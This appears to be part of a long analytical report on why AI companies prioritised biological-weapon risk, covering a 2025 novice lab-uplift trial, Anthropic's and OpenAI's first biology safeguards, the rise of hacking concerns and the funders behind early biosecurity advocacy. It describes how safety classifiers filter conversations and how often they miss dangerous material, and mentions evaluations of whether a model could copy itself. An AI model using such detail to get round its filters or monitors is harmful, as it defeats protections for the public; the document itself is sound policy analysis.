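All these studies assessed only written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the largest trial so far in a real laboratory, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

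The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual filters on dangerous biology turned off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Everyone received a four-hour lesson in using language models before learning which group they were in.

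The participants had five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in research. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

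Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The difference is too small to show that either group did better, since two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order.

So few people finished that the trial was much less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had intended. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

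The results for partial progress look better for the models:

- In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, which just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session the gap was 80 to 63 per cent, and it was significant.
- People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.

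Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that someone with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access to a language model may have had no effect or even lowered the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have tripled it. They added this analysis afterwards because completion rates were low, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered. Together, the results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably gave novices a little help with single tasks.

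The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in that they could work only 20 hours a week and were not allowed to study the subject at home, whereas a determined attacker could take as long as he liked.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it.

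### Why the computer tests and the laboratory trial disagree

Zhang and colleagues gave participants many of the same models as Hong and colleagues did, so their results must differ largely because of the tasks they set. Hong and colleagues' records suggest several reasons.

Experts write most test questions, in technical language and with all the necessary details, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and notice if the answer is wrong. Novices also tend to get less out of a model than it is capable of. Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. In the laboratory, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40 per cent of those with access to models never uploaded a picture.

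Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think them less useful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. These results are roughly what one would expect from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge.

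But the models also made plain mistakes. In the DNA task they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues found that people with models ordered materials sooner but, because of these mistakes, were no more likely to order the right ones. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the participants' conversations. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

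This makes the trial less reassuring about later models. A more knowledgeable chatbot might not help the novices much if they failed because they lacked manual skill, but better advice could make a real difference if they failed because the advice was wrong. A chart in Rodriguez and colleagues' article shows the accuracy of the advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026. More accurate advice doesn't necessarily make novices more successful, though, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

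Others at SecureBio doubt that tacit knowledge offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic skills. One of Hong and colleagues' results supports them, as more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be difficult without a teacher. But about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the three central tasks, even though the trial spared them several problems an attacker would face.

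### Whether to wait for proof

Developers have responded to the lack of proof mainly by pointing to how fast AI is progressing. In March 2025 Anthropic said that its models did not yet substantially raise the risk but were getting closer to doing so. It was therefore investing in stronger safeguards so they would be ready in time. OpenAI's point about the harm that could follow from missing a danger supports the same policy.

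Two major new models came out during the laboratory trial's eight weeks, and another six months passed between the last session and publication. A developer that waited for such a trial before protecting each model would have replaced the model before the results arrived. Hong and colleagues warned against using their figures as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems.

That is a strong argument for preparing safeguards early, but a weaker one for ranking biology first, because it applies equally to any ability that is improving quickly, including hacking. It also needs some limit, or a developer could dismiss every reassuring trial on the grounds that the next model will be better. To set one, developers would have to decide how much uplift is too much. OpenAI had no answer in January 2024, and two years later Hong and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on what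 counted as meaningful uplift for a novice.

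## The first safeguards for biology and the rival claim of cyberattacks

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model for the first time under their stricter rules for dangerous capabilities, in both cases because of biological risks. Both companies said they did not know whether the model had reached the threshold, and neither waited for a trial to find out.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 was a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how Anthropic applied this threshold to Claude Opus 4. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold for the ordinary safeguards, but had improved on some of the proxy tasks for weapons work. Anthropic therefore decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards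 to its next and most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards to be ready before it needed them and expected to have to improve them through use.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tasks. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that it was different in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic did not think it came close to the threshold.

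When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still working out whether the model had reached the threshold for stronger safeguards. Its policy required those safeguards if a model reached the threshold, but also if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic's tests could no longer show that Opus 4 was far enough below, so the company could not release it under the old safeguards. Anthropic also found that these judgements took longer as models approached a threshold, so a company preparing a launch will often find it easier to add the safeguards than to finish the assessment.

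The threshold covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but Anthropic's new filters at first blocked only information about biological weapons. The company said this in a footnote and added that it was considering extending the filters to some of the other kinds. Few passages in its documents show more clearly that it ranked biological weapons above the others.

The filters are separate language models that read what users write and what Claude answers, and stop a narrow class of replies. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. Its advisers thought most of the danger came from repeated help over a long period, so it did not try to block every individual fact. It also reviewed conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to look for weaknesses and exempted some vetted organisations from the filters.

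Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. The model is a large file, so copying it at that speed would take a long time and give the company a better chance of noticing the theft.

Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. Instead it extended them to later models, including Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

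### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach the high level of capability in biology. It considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The company no longer relied on its 2022 advice to release models, watch for misuse and adjust, at least for biology.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that models could not yet create completely new threats (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). He said OpenAI was more concerned that people would copy what experts already knew how to do.

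On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step research. It was the first OpenAI product rated "high" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI thought that several improvements since then, each of which looked minor by itself, could together push a model over it.

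The test results were quite mixed:

- On practical virology problems, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score.
- On repairing faulty laboratory methods, it did better than OpenAI's other models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates.
- SecureBio chose ten very difficult biology questions that required a thorough search of the literature. The agent answered four correctly, whereas o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had averaged 1.5.
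- Experts from Signature Science, a firm that works on national security and the life sciences, found that it gave no significant help in designing new threats that were both feasible and dangerous.

OpenAI also had seven specialists spend three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. They thought it could save a lot of time, particularly for graduate students and researchers from other fields with laboratory experience. They thought undergraduates would still need practical skill and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The threshold, however, was about novices. The specialists thought a resourceful, persistent novice could become a real threat, but this was their opinion, and none of these tests compared novices who had the agent with novices who had only the internet.

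OpenAI's own analysis of possible attackers also went beyond the threshold. Its advisers had worried that experts might use the model to make or modify known threats, so OpenAI added protections against that before the launch.

The resulting safeguards check all the agent's traffic. A fast program identifies anything about biology and passes it to a second model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical advice on research that someone could misuse. The company bans users who try to create a biological threat, and in extreme cases may notify the police.

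Heidecke had said in June that OpenAI needed "near perfection". On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. These figures do not measure how often the whole system fails, because the model is only one of several layers and ordinary requests are easier to judge. OpenAI chose to block some legitimate biology to catch more of the dangerous material, and planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

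In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called the classification a significant step. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical piece, asked OpenAI to say whether it had the protection against theft that its framework required at the high level. It added that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check the answer.

The same system card rated the agent's hacking ability as similar to o3's and below the high level. OpenAI then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as reaching the high level in biology too, again without definitive evidence. So for a time biology was the leading concern in practice, because it was the danger that activated the safeguards.

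Amodei had told the Senate in July 2023 that the danger might become real in two to three years. Opus 4 came out two months before that period began, and ChatGPT agent just as it began. These releases support his forecast less than their timing suggests, because neither company had established that its model was dangerous, and Amodei himself ran one of the companies.

### Why the companies say they chose biology

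Anthropic gave its fullest explanation that September, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It noted that every leading developer's safety framework mentioned biological risk, and acknowledged that this might seem odd, since chatbots are general-purpose and companies could prioritize many other threats. It described biological attacks as unlikely events with a very large impact.

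Its first reason for concern was that a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker targets. The second was that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and widely available equipment had made materials less of an obstacle.

This second reason partly answers 1a3orn's objection that information may not be what stops people. If materials have become easier to get, knowledge and skill make up more of the remaining difficulty, and a model that supplies knowledge matters more. But easier access also means that some of the danger has nothing to do with AI, and it doesn't show how much of the remaining difficulty is manual skill.

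Anthropic had some evidence on both points. In one set of trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unprotected version of Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. But Claude made no visible difference in a 2024 laboratory trial, where all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those without it. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought, but acknowledged that the trial was very small and the tasks fairly basic.

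It hoped to learn more from a larger laboratory study it was helping to fund through the Frontier Model Forum. The study was very probably the trial Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, in which about as many novices succeeded with language models as without them.

A month before those results appeared, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", because its potential for destruction is very large and it is difficult to defend against. A disease spreads by itself, while a government has to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for many people, usually after much of the damage is done.

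His central argument is that causing mass destruction takes both motive and ability, which seldom occur in the same person. Someone who can make a pathogen has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose, whereas a disturbed person who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the discipline to acquire the skill. A model that patiently guided an average person through the whole process, as technical support guides someone through a computer problem, would give the ability to people who already had the motive.

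Amodei thought the best objection, which he had rarely heard, was that such people might not want to use a biological weapon even if they could. The attacker might catch the disease, could not easily choose the victims and would have to work patiently for months. He conceded that he would bet against an attack as soon as one became widely possible, but he thought there was a serious risk of a major attack across millions of people over several years. His Senate testimony had not addressed how likely anyone was to try. He now did, although he still offered no estimate.

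Amodei was less careful about the evidence. He wrote that by the end of 2023 language models were clearly providing information on some steps that Google could not. But Casagrande had said in December 2023 that his red-teaming for Anthropic could not establish this. Amodei also wrote that by mid-2025 models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did not establish a gain of that size. He may have been relying on exercises with written plans, where Anthropic had seen much larger gains.

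Amodei's phrase about biology, often quoted without its context, comes from a chapter on how individuals and small groups might use AI to destroy things. In the next chapter he wrote that people should worry, probably "substantially more so", about governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize or hold power. Biology is therefore his greatest worry among destructive uses, but not among all misuses of AI.

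Other leaders seem to agree with him about biology, at least in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that almost every AI leader its reporters asked was most worried about a pathogen that spread too widely and quickly to stop. The column does not name them or say how many there were. It also cites a survey in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar means of mass harm at 12 per cent by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. That figure is not an estimate for pandemics, because the category is broader than biology and the survey counted $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

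### The letter to Congress, June 2026

Company chiefs also put their concern in writing. On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, technologists and former officials published an appeal to make DNA screening compulsory, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). It had 69 signatories, according to NSCEB (2026), the newsletter of a congressional commission on biotechnology. They included Esvelt, Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang.

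The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) asks Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA check both the sequence and the customer before they ship an order. Makers of the machines that produce DNA would have similar duties. Suppliers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace an order that got past the checks.

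The signatories wrote that AI systems now did better than virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory work, but that the evidence on present-day threats was "genuinely mixed". This was more cautious than Amodei's essay five months earlier. The text had to suit signatories with very different opinions of AI, including Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*. They stated that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

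The letter is therefore good evidence that the companies wanted action on biology, but it does not show that all 69 people put biology ahead of other dangers. The AI companies also gave up fairly little by supporting it, because the new duties would fall on another industry. The request seemed acceptable to that industry, since several DNA manufacturers and the chair of its main screening consortium also signed.

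*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already introduced a bill in February to require screening of orders and customers, and that it was moving slowly.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan dated 4 June, also promoted GPT-Rosalind, a biological research model the company had introduced in April. By then OpenAI was selling AI for biology while asking Congress to guard against its misuse. The two aims are compatible, but its commercial interest gave the company another reason to want safeguards that did not depend on restricting its models.

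### Hacking reaches the same level

By the time of the letter, biology was no longer the only danger that OpenAI rated high. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, as high in biology but not in cybersecurity, and predicted that its models would soon reach high in cybersecurity too. It treated the model's successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as high in both when it released it on 5 February 2026, less than seven months after ChatGPT agent.

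OpenAI's reasoning was almost the same as it had been for biology. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the cyber threshold, but could not rule it out. It also used similar safeguards, which the company listed as including safety training, automated monitoring, enforcement and "trusted access for advanced capabilities" (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei had told the Senate that dealing with nearer dangers could serve as practice for controlling more autonomous AI. At OpenAI, safeguards for biology seem to have served first as practice for safeguards against hacking. The company had already decided how to act on uncertain test results, monitor users and give trusted users more access, and in February 2026 it could apply much of this to hacking.

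Hacking then overtook biology as a concern. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) describes as able to find weaknesses in most software. In September OpenAI rated a model critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had used its highest level for any danger. The following month Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.1 Terra met the same threshold.

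That September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for new ones. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scales are not exactly comparable, but this result corresponds roughly to OpenAI's high level in biology, not its critical one. By these measures, hacking had reached the top of OpenAI's scale, while biology was still a step below the top of Anthropic's.

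The finding on Opus 5.5 goes further than the one on Opus 4. In May 2025 Anthropic could say only that it had not ruled out a dangerous level of help with known weapons from Opus 4. Sixteen months later it judged that Opus 5.5 had reached that level.

### What companies fear and what they hold back

Attackers had already used AI for large-scale hacking, including state espionage, but Amodei gave two reasons for spending less of his essay on cyberattacks than on biology. He thought cyberattacks were much less likely to kill people, and certainly would not kill as many as biological attacks could. He also saw more hope that defenders could keep up with attackers. Neither reason depends on how good models are at hacking, so OpenAI giving a model its highest cyber rating would not be a reason for him to change his view.

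The safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks have also restricted different things. For biology, the companies mostly let the public use the models, including Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and blocked some of their answers. The filters have been in place since 2025, and every user's conversations pass through them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's filters made up close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some models.

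Companies have gone further with hacking, limiting who could use a model at all. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training amid concerns about hacking, Free Press Journal reported. That same month Anthropic loosened its limits on biology because researchers had complained. The biology safeguards may still affect more people, but by the autumn of 2026 companies were clearly more willing to delay training or keep models from the public over hacking than over biology.

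Part of the explanation is probably that delaying a model's public release does more good in cybersecurity than in biology. If a developer first gives a model only to people who maintain important software, they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same help. A few months may be enough to fix many programs. Giving biologists early access could help them develop a vaccine or a better way to detect an outbreak, but it would not make the rest of the population immune before the public release.

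It is also easier to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks than its ability to help cause a pandemic. A developer can build a copy of a company's network and let the model attack it. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent, which failed to break into a simulated online shop without being given part of the solution. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a pandemic, so companies combine written questions, harmless laboratory work and expert opinion. Semafor, summarising a Financial Times report in September 2026, wrote that the risks were harder to assess in bioscience than in cybersecurity. It quoted an AI safety expert who feared "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio".

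Before an attack, a developer would find it hard to recognise that its model had become able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It would probably see only another rise in test scores, much like the one that led Anthropic to add safeguards to Opus 4. By contrast, when a model finds a serious flaw in a widely used program, engineers can confirm it the same day.

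## The people and funders behind the early focus on biology

AI developers prioritised the risk of biological weapons before anyone had measured how much a chatbot would help someone make one. They had to rely on judgement, much of it from a fairly small group of people. Four of them appear repeatedly in the events of 2023: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jason Matheny of RAND, Kevin Esvelt of MIT and Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific. Three of the four had some link to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder of work on both AI and pandemics. These links are fairly easy to document, but their effects are much harder to show.

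### Four careers

The New York Times described Amodei as a "trained biologist", which is roughly accurate. His Princeton doctorate was in physics, but he studied the electrical activity of networks of nerve cells, and he then did research at Stanford's medical school. This background probably made him better able than most technology executives to judge a chatbot's answers about laboratory work. It may also have made biology a natural subject for him to try first, but that is a guess about his motives.

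Matheny studied catastrophic risks before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. His official RAND biography, *Jason Matheny* (2023), lists a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health. Early in his career he assessed the risks of biological weapons and pandemics at the Center for Biosecurity, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) used asteroids as a worked example to argue that preventing even a very unlikely extinction event could be worth a great deal, because it would also save everyone who might live in the future. He also directed research at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied such risks.

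He then moved into government to run IARPA, which develops technology for American intelligence agencies. He later founded CSET at Georgetown and, according to CSET, held three titles at once in the Biden White House, all in technology and national security. He took over RAND in July 2022. When he warned senators about AI-designed pathogens in March 2023, he had been writing about human extinction for about 16 years, and his career gave officials good reason to take the warning seriously.

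On 19 September 2023, the day its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, Anthropic named Matheny as one of five trustees of a new oversight body. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have no financial interest in the company but can elect a growing share of its board, including a majority within four years. Anthropic expected them to deal with long-term questions, such as whether its leaders had enough incentive to check new models for catastrophic risks. Another trustee was Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself.

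Matheny left that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. His seat can hardly explain why Anthropic started with biology, because Gryphon's project had begun seven months before the announcement. It gives more reason to ask about RAND's independence, because in the weeks before Biden signed an AI order that RAND had helped to draft, Matheny was both running RAND and helping to oversee a company the order would affect. RAND said it had reviewed the seat for possible conflicts.

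Esvelt runs a research group at MIT and is probably best known for inventing a gene drive based on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A gene drive makes an engineered trait spread through a wild species by itself. He later campaigned for better monitoring of new pathogens and for screening of all synthetic DNA, which the MIT classroom paper also recommended.

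The New York Times called Esvelt "something of a Cassandra" in his field and reported that he had consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. It gave no dates, so its report is not evidence that either company was following his advice in 2023. The two companies don't always agree with him. He thinks companies should withhold a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. When he gave the newspaper transcripts of alarming answers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said the answers lacked the detail an attacker would need.

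Casagrande, the former United Nations weapons inspector, came to the subject through arms control. Brendan Bordelon's long Politico article on Open Philanthropy's connections, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), does not mention him or Gryphon. But Anthropic, RAND and OpenAI all used Gryphon for their early studies, so the firm had a commercial interest in the subject regardless of who funded its clients. Casagrande nevertheless told senators plainly what the tests had failed to show.

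### An older list of dangers

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how they can do the most good. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) names early figures in the movement, including the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who set up Open Philanthropy with his wife, Cari Tuna.

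Many effective altruists came to care most about existential risks. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined these as threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence directly before a genetically engineered disease among the ways this could happen suddenly.

In *The Precipice* (2020), published more than two years before ChatGPT, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with human ones, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His pandemic estimate covered any engineered pandemic, whoever caused it, and was not specifically about chatbots helping novices.

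These were personal judgements, and other methods give very different results. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* lists estimates that Millett and Snyder-Beattie made in 2017 with several models. One estimate, for potentially pandemic pathogens, starts at a 0.00016 per cent chance of extinction per century. Ord's figure is about 20,000 times as high, partly because he counted more kinds of disaster, but the gap also shows how little anyone knew. Millett and Snyder-Beattie still thought that reducing the risk was good value, for much the same reason Matheny had given in 2007, which was that the loss would include all future generations.

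This reasoning gives enormous weight to anything that might kill nearly everyone, and hardly any to the fraud, spam and propaganda that filled AI developers' lists of misuse from 2019 to 2022. Someone who had learned the older ranking would start with the worst case. AI and engineered disease were already at the top of that ranking, and a chatbot that could discuss virology combined the two.

However, Zabel (2017), speaking for Open Philanthropy, told effective altruists that they had known about biosecurity for a while but had not looked into it as deeply as AI, farm animal welfare or global poverty.

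### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy paid for work on both dangers, often at the same institutions. Bordelon reported these grants:

- RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both.
- CSET received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Nearly all its money came from Open Philanthropy.
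- The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million in late 2022.
- OpenAI received $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for work on safety and bought it no shares.

Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants to people behind the 2023 papers. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn found that it had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, which employed two authors of the MIT classroom paper, and $77,000 to Sandbrink, who used that exercise as evidence. It had also given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose policy paper cited both. These sources could look independent to a reader following the policy paper's footnotes, although they shared a funder.

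Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to the AI developers. Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and used to share a home with her brother Dario. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to VentureBeat. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors in 2023. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and told Politico that any profit would go to his philanthropy.

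None of this shows that the money changed anyone's mind. Matheny wrote about extinction long before RAND received its grants, and he testified to the Senate in March 2023, a month before the first of the two grants Bordelon describes. Esvelt had been warning about synthetic biology for years. Open Philanthropy seems to have looked for people who already shared its concerns and given them the means to hire staff, run studies and talk to officials. A funder can have a large influence this way without telling anyone what to conclude, because it affects how many people with a given view work in the field and how often officials hear from them.

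### The fellows in Congress

Politico's main complaint was about Washington. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

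By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators whom Bordelon called Schumer's top lieutenants on AI legislation. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity. Another fellow had joined Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI. That connection is awkward because Blumenthal chaired the hearings at which Altman and Amodei testified, but Bordelon did not report that the fellow had any part in them, and Blumenthal's office said the senator made his own decisions.

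The clearest case of the warnings about biology reaching a senator involved RAND. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, emphasizing biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". In April 2023 Alstott had also circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, it was unfinished.

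Two computer scientists made the main argument against this to Bordelon. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that attention to existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the worry about cataclysmic AI "speculative science fiction". Both also thought licensing would protect the leading companies.

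At least one biosecurity specialist also objected. VentureBeat recounted in January 2024 that a later Politico article had quoted an anonymous researcher in Washington who called the funders linked to effective altruism "an epic infiltration". An anonymous remark is weak evidence, though the researcher's wish not to be named may reflect the funder's importance in the field. The specialists who openly criticised the focus on chatbots, such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Montague, argued mostly about laboratory work and evidence.

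Horizon denied that it promoted particular policies or selected fellows for their belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy was less clear when it described the programme in August 2022. It said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. It added that it funded many people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe.

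Private funding of government staff was not new either. Congress has let non-profits pay for such fellows since 1970, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs a similar scheme. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how a philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. These precedents make it less likely that such funding alone explains why biology became so prominent a concern, though they don't remove the conflict of interest.

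Senator Ted Cruz later made a stronger charge in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee. He claimed that Biden's order contained all six recommendations Alstott had given the Senate. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies and described Matheny as a member of Anthropic's Trust, which Matheny had left nine months earlier. Even if the order did contain all six recommendations, the White House might have taken them from RAND or already agreed with them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* criticized the network but cautioned that officials' ties to CSET did not mean CSET's donors dictated their opinions.

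### Concern from outside the network

Many people had worried about biological attacks independently of effective altruists. The American government had planned for such attacks for decades, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a group made up mostly of army officers wrote about engineered diseases in CTC Sentinel (2022), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. They thought that amateurs lacked the knowledge to make a disease more dangerous, and that a trained person might have the knowledge but not necessarily the materials and facilities.

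That is useful independent evidence. Its account of the obstacles even suggests why a chatbot might matter, since the officers thought amateurs lacked knowledge. But it shows concern about biology, and moving from that concern to regulating chatbots was a separate step.

Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had worked on AI long before effective altruists arrived in Washington, and that anyone who thought officials "are somehow being duped" was wrong. His company had taken no philanthropic money. But he was speaking about AI risks in general, so his reply does not show that officials came to focus on biology independently.

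Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technology with Open Philanthropy's support, gave a different explanation. He said that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone who had worked on the subject for long had a decent chance of having dealt with them in some way. This fairly explains why the ties were so common, but it also implies that one community had a large part in setting the field's early questions.

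Shared funding doesn't make an argument false, and the funded institutions did not always produce the findings the network theory would predict. A few months after RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, its trial found no significant benefit from chatbots. Batalis, who questioned whether AI changed much for novices, worked at CSET. Open Philanthropy also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where one researcher argued that developing a working weapon was a far greater obstacle than basic knowledge. In a comment on *Propaganda or Science*, someone who spent 18 months at a funded organisation recalled only one case in which Open Philanthropy asked for work on a particular subject.

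The apparent neglect of the Future of Humanity Institute paper is more troubling. 1a3orn found no mention of it on the main forums where effective altruists and AI safety researchers write, or even on the institute's own website. If the network introduced a bias, it may have come less from what the network paid people to write than from what its members noticed and cited, which requires no intent from any funder. People who fear a danger tend to pass on the papers that confirm it, and a policy researcher in a hurry finds those papers first.

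### Whether biology would have risen anyway

The main alternative to the network explanation is that concern about biology would have arisen without special promoters. Covid-19 had just killed millions of people, a worse pandemic was easy to imagine, and chatbots had begun to answer questions about science. White House staff had heard about the danger by the time a cabinet member asked ChatGPT for a bioweapon, but the cabinet member could easily have thought of that question without a briefing.

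Biology became a higher priority only after a model could discuss it competently, which fits both explanations equally well. Neither the pandemic nor the network was enough by itself. Covid had been spreading for two years when OpenAI published its March 2022 review of misuse, which did not mention biology. The 2018 report on malicious use contained no biological scenario, even though researchers from institutes that studied existential risk had helped to write it.

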